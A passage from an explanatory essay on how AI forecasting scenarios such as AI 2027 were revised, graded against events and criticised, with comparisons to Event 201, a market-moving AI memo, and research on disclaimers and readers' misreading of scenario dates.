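Kokotajlo's median therefore moved two to three years later in the nine months after publication, then earlier by about half as much. Critics who said the authors kept postponing doomsday were right about 2025 but not 2026. The two men also disagreed by at least three years throughout the period after publication, although the title suggests a single shared date.

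In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland also revised their median forecasts for the arrival of an "automated coder", a system so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

They based much of this change on measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests how long a coding task AI systems can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. They had thought this length was doubling every five and a half months, but now estimated four months (Kokotajlo) or four and a half (Lifland). Kokotajlo also cut the length of the tasks that an automated coder would need to complete 80 per cent of the time from three years to one, because Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A threefold reduction is about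 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling this decision alone would bring the date forward by about six months. New evidence prompted the decision, but nobody had measured how long the tasks need to be.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported slightly earlier dates and somewhat more confidence, because three ways of estimating when an automated coder will arrive had given similar answers. These methods used METR's task lengths, AI companies' revenue and estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they could have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

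The August update also says that the forecasts now assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. Previously, some of the authors had made a different assumption from the one the project's documents implied. The clarification makes the forecasts easier to understand but harder to score. If AGI has not arrived by 2032 and governments have restricted AI development in the meantime, the authors can say their condition was not met.

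### Grading the story

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project also compared its scenario with events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on measurable predictions was at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and judged most descriptive predictions to be on schedule.

The individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, the best score was predicted to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5 per cent, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

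These results were averaged within categories before being combined into the overall figure, because seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power. Without that step, the average pace would have been 75 per cent and the median 84.

In August the project put the pace higher, at roughly 70 to 90 per cent, and Kokotajlo used 75. AI coding had improved quickly since the earlier figure, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the project had also removed older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 test scores on which progress had been slowest.

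Kokotajlo uses the pace to make a new forecast. At 75 per cent, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 per cent in early 2028. This works only if the world is following roughly the path in the story, and in some respects it isn't. In AI 2027 one American company leads its rivals by three to nine months, but the project estimated that the real lead at the end of 2025 was two months at most. By mid-2026 in the story, China's government has begun merging the country's AI research into one project. The authors think they would have heard if this had happened, and concede that "China Wakes Up" has not come true. Using a single figure for pace means counting such differences as delays, although some may mean that events are taking a different path.

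The authors chose the predictions, the measures and the averaging method, so an independent grader might reach a different figure. Still, few scenario writers score their past predictions and publish the ones they got wrong.

### Whether exact dates mislead

A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of AI 2027's timeline models in June 2025. One of its main targets was a curve that the authors used to extrapolate the length of task AI can complete. On this curve, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes *T* months, an infinite number of doublings takes only

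T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T.

With a first doubling of five months, the length of task would become infinite after 50 months. Ten doublings would take about 33 months and twenty about 44. Requiring an automated coder to complete tasks a thousand times longer would therefore delay its arrival by only 11 months, compared with 50 months if the doubling time were constant. Titotal found that even drastic changes to the assumed ability of today's systems hardly affected the model's answer, and argued that neither theory nor past data justified the curve. Titotal objected less to rough models than to people treating them as rigorous and basing serious decisions on them.

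The authors accepted several of these points. They agreed that a graph they had shared did not represent a typical run of their model, and they dropped one of their arguments for the accelerating curve. They defended other guesses as better than the alternatives. In July 2025 Lifland moved his median forecast for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model and a METR experiment in which AI tools had slowed down experienced programmers. The project replaced the model in December.

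The faulty graph shows how much can depend on a detail that few readers would check. By February 2026, the length of task that AI could complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a correctly drawn AI 2027 curve, or roughly on schedule. Compared with the faulty curve that had been shared, the same growth was only 0.66 times the pace, or about a third too slow.

The authors reply that claims about the future are usually too vague to check, and that concrete ones let people work out years later who was right. They also offered to bet on their forecasts. One reader of Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, proposed a bet that US economic output would not grow by more than 20 per cent a year over any five-year period ending by 2030. To make such a bet, both sides have to say exactly what they expect, but people who expect humanity to die in 2030 have little reason to care about the winnings.

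According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, the economist Tyler Cowen thought the work should have been submitted to a journal, and Zvi Mowshowitz answered that the public argument was the peer review. Kokotajlo told another commenter that he and his coauthors had always spread their probabilities over several years and that their medians were later than 2027. The commenter replied that 2027 had still become the project's "claim to fame."

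The two sides are mostly talking about different readers. Titotal could find the errors because the project had published exact numbers and the code behind them, and the forecasts improved as a result. Most people who encountered the date never saw the critique or the corrections. The project could have given specialists the same numbers without putting a year in the title.

### A pandemic exercise and a market scare

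Event 201 shows that a scenario can cause trouble by resembling real events too closely. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation held this tabletop exercise in New York on 18 October 2019. Fifteen leaders from business, government and public health faced a fictional coronavirus that spread from pigs to people and killed 65 million in 18 months. The first reports of Covid-19 came from Wuhan about ten weeks later.

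In January 2020 the centre had to state that it had not made a prediction and did not expect the new virus to kill 65 million people. Conspiracy theorists claimed that the organisers had planned the pandemic. The organisers had a more ordinary reason to choose a coronavirus, since two others, SARS and MERS, had already caused deadly outbreaks this century. The exercise would also have been a poor forecast. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, less than a quarter of the exercise's total, even though the exercise covered a shorter period.

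In February 2026 Citrini Research, a financial research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" with the investor Alap Shah. It takes the form of a memo from June 2028, when AI has replaced so many office workers that unemployment is above 10 per cent and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38 per cent from its peak. The introduction calls it a scenario, not a prediction. It appeared on a Sunday, and the next day the S&P 500 fell about 1 per cent. Shares in several companies mentioned in the memo, including American Express and DoorDash, fell considerably more. Many news reports linked the falls to the memo.

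Other events also contributed to the fall. The Supreme Court had struck down many of President Trump's tariffs on the Friday, and he announced new ones over the weekend. On the Monday, IBM's shares lost about 13 per cent after Anthropic said that its AI could help to modernise the old programming language on which much of IBM's business depends. Investors had also been selling software shares for weeks because of AI. The falls in the companies named in the memo are better evidence of its influence than the fall in the whole market, but Citrini had picked companies exposed to AI, which might have fallen anyway. If, for example, a named payments company lost 7 per cent and a similar one that the memo did not mention lost 4, the memo could plausibly account for about 3 of the 7 points.

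Even if the memo did cause share prices to fall, that would not show that investors had mistaken it for a prediction. An investor who raised their estimate of the chance of such a crisis from 2 to 5 per cent, and expected it to cut share prices by 38 per cent, should value shares about 1.1 per cent lower (0.03 × 38). The investor would still think the crisis very unlikely. A scenario can therefore change share prices if it makes investors think about a risk they had neglected, even when they all understand that it is only a scenario.

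### When the unrealistic pace was the better guess

By contrast, Intelligence Rising's designers had concluded by 2024 that the game's deliberately fast pace was closer to real events than their own expectations had been.

Telling players in the debrief that the timeline was artificially fast can mislead them. A player who heard this in 2020 and therefore expected slower progress would have ended up with a less accurate view than one who ignored the warning. Organisers can avoid this by explaining why they chose the pace and giving their own range of dates, without implying that the true pace must be slower.

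### Distress among readers

Soon after AI 2027 came out, a reader of Astral Codex Ten told the authors that most people the reader knew who took it seriously had reacted with "hopeless, inert despair". The reader wanted the authors to call publicly for a pause, because a prediction alone gave people nothing to do.

This is one person's account of their acquaintances, and nobody appears to have published a survey of distress among the scenario's readers. A reader in despair may already have been anxious about AI or other things. But the complaint deserves attention even from people who think the authors are right about the danger. Fear can be a reasonable response to a real threat, and the authors hoped it would lead readers to act, but someone who concludes that nothing can be done suffers the fear without acting on it.

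The authors replied that much could still be done and promised recommendations. Their full plan, AI 2040, came out about 15 months later. In another discussion, Kokotajlo said he cared about readers' mental health but that his priority was to work out what might happen and describe it clearly. He hoped the slowdown ending had helped. It may have, but humans survive in that ending only because of several lucky breaks, which may not comfort a reader who notices them.

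Players of World Climate reported more hope as well as more urgency, which is some evidence that an exercise can raise concern without causing despair. They could try out solutions and watch the projected temperature fall, whereas readers of a scenario cannot change its ending. A researcher could test whether this matters by giving one group the race ending alone and another the same ending followed by a list of practical steps, then measuring anxiety and hope a day and a month later.

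### Whether race stories encourage a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race between countries could be dangerous even if no race was under way, because it could discourage cooperation and push governments to cut corners. Most of the scenarios and games described here involve such a race. A minister who reads that China will steal the leading model in 2027 may decide to speed up AI development, and Chinese officials may respond likewise.

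Whether this could happen depends on what the competitors want. In the example of ShallowMind and ClosedAI, each company does better by taking the risky step whatever it expects the other to do, so a story that changes its expectations changes nothing. But competitors may prefer to be careful as long as their rivals are careful too. Here is an example with invented payoffs:

| | The other side slows down | The other side races |
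|---|---|---|
| We slow down | 4 | 0 |
| We race | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the chance that the other side will slow down, slowing down is worth 4*p* to us and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, so slowing down is better only if *p* is more than two thirds. Two governments that each put *p* at 70 per cent will both slow down. If a frightening story lowers both estimates to 60 per cent, both will race, and each will think the story was right about the other. A believable story about a successful treaty could have the reverse effect.

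So a modest change in expectations could make a large difference, but only to competitors already close to the threshold. There is little evidence that AI scenarios have caused such a change. In the pilot experiment with 42 people, those who imagined a crisis with China gave higher estimates of future cooperation. After reading AI 2027, Vice-president Vance did mention China when he answered a question about pausing AI, but American officials and AI companies had worried about Chinese competition long before the scenario appeared. The AI Futures Project notes in the introduction to AI 2027 that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already predicted AGI within five years, and that OpenAI had said it was aiming for superintelligence.

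AI 2027 could also influence readers in the other direction, since the race ends in extinction in one branch and its authors prefer the branch in which the leading company slows down. Readers could conclude either that China must not win or that nobody wins a race. To find out which conclusion is more common, researchers could ask people before and after reading whether they would support a verified agreement with China and whether they expect China to keep it.

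### Which safeguards work

Authors and organisers use several methods to stop people from taking an illustration for a prediction. Researchers have tested versions of most of them, though not with AI scenarios.

Studies have found that multiple scenarios can widen people's ranges of estimates without making them less confident. Adding an ending also conveys uncertainty only about the question on which the endings differ. AI 2027's two endings share the same date for automated coding, so they remind readers that the outcome is uncertain but not that the date is. An alternative version in which the same milestones arrive in 2032 would have been a better safeguard against headlines that treated the date as a prediction.

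The evidence on stated probabilities is more encouraging. David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that people who read the UN climate panel's reports interpreted phrases such as "very likely" as much less extreme than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range next to the phrase brought readers closer to the intended meaning. Admitting uncertainty may also do little harm to an author's credibility. In experiments that Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published in 2020, giving a numerical range around a figure reduced trust in it only slightly. However, those experiments concerned present facts, such as unemployment, and readers might find a range of decades for the arrival of AGI much less useful.

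**Disclaimers.** Green and Brock found that labelling a story as fact or fiction made little difference to its effect on readers' beliefs. On 22 November 2025, AI 2027 added a note to its opening page saying that its authors did not know when AGI would arrive and that their medians had been later than 2027. The articles they complained about were still published after that. Journalists may not have gone back to the page, and any disclaimer has this weakness if it isn't repeated where the date is quoted.

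A 1975 experiment by Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard suggests that what the organiser says in a debrief matters a great deal. Students tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and received false scores. The researchers then told them that the scores had been fixed in advance, yet students who had received high scores still rated their ability higher than those who had received low ones. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers also explained how such impressions can survive after people learn that the evidence was false. The facilitator of an AI game could likewise tell players that the timeline was an assumption and that it may still affect their expectations when they next read about AI.

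Nobody appears to have tested a debrief of this kind in an AI game. A test would be easy to run on written scenarios, because readers' answers can be checked against a correct one. Researchers could show people the opening page of AI 2027 with its original title, with a title that contains no year, or with a small chart of the authors' probabilities, and then ask what chance Kokotajlo gave to AGI arriving by the end of 2027. His median was 2028, so anyone who answers "more than 50 per cent" has misread the scenario. If 60 per cent of readers made this mistake with the original page and 45 per cent with the chart, groups of about 170 people would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.
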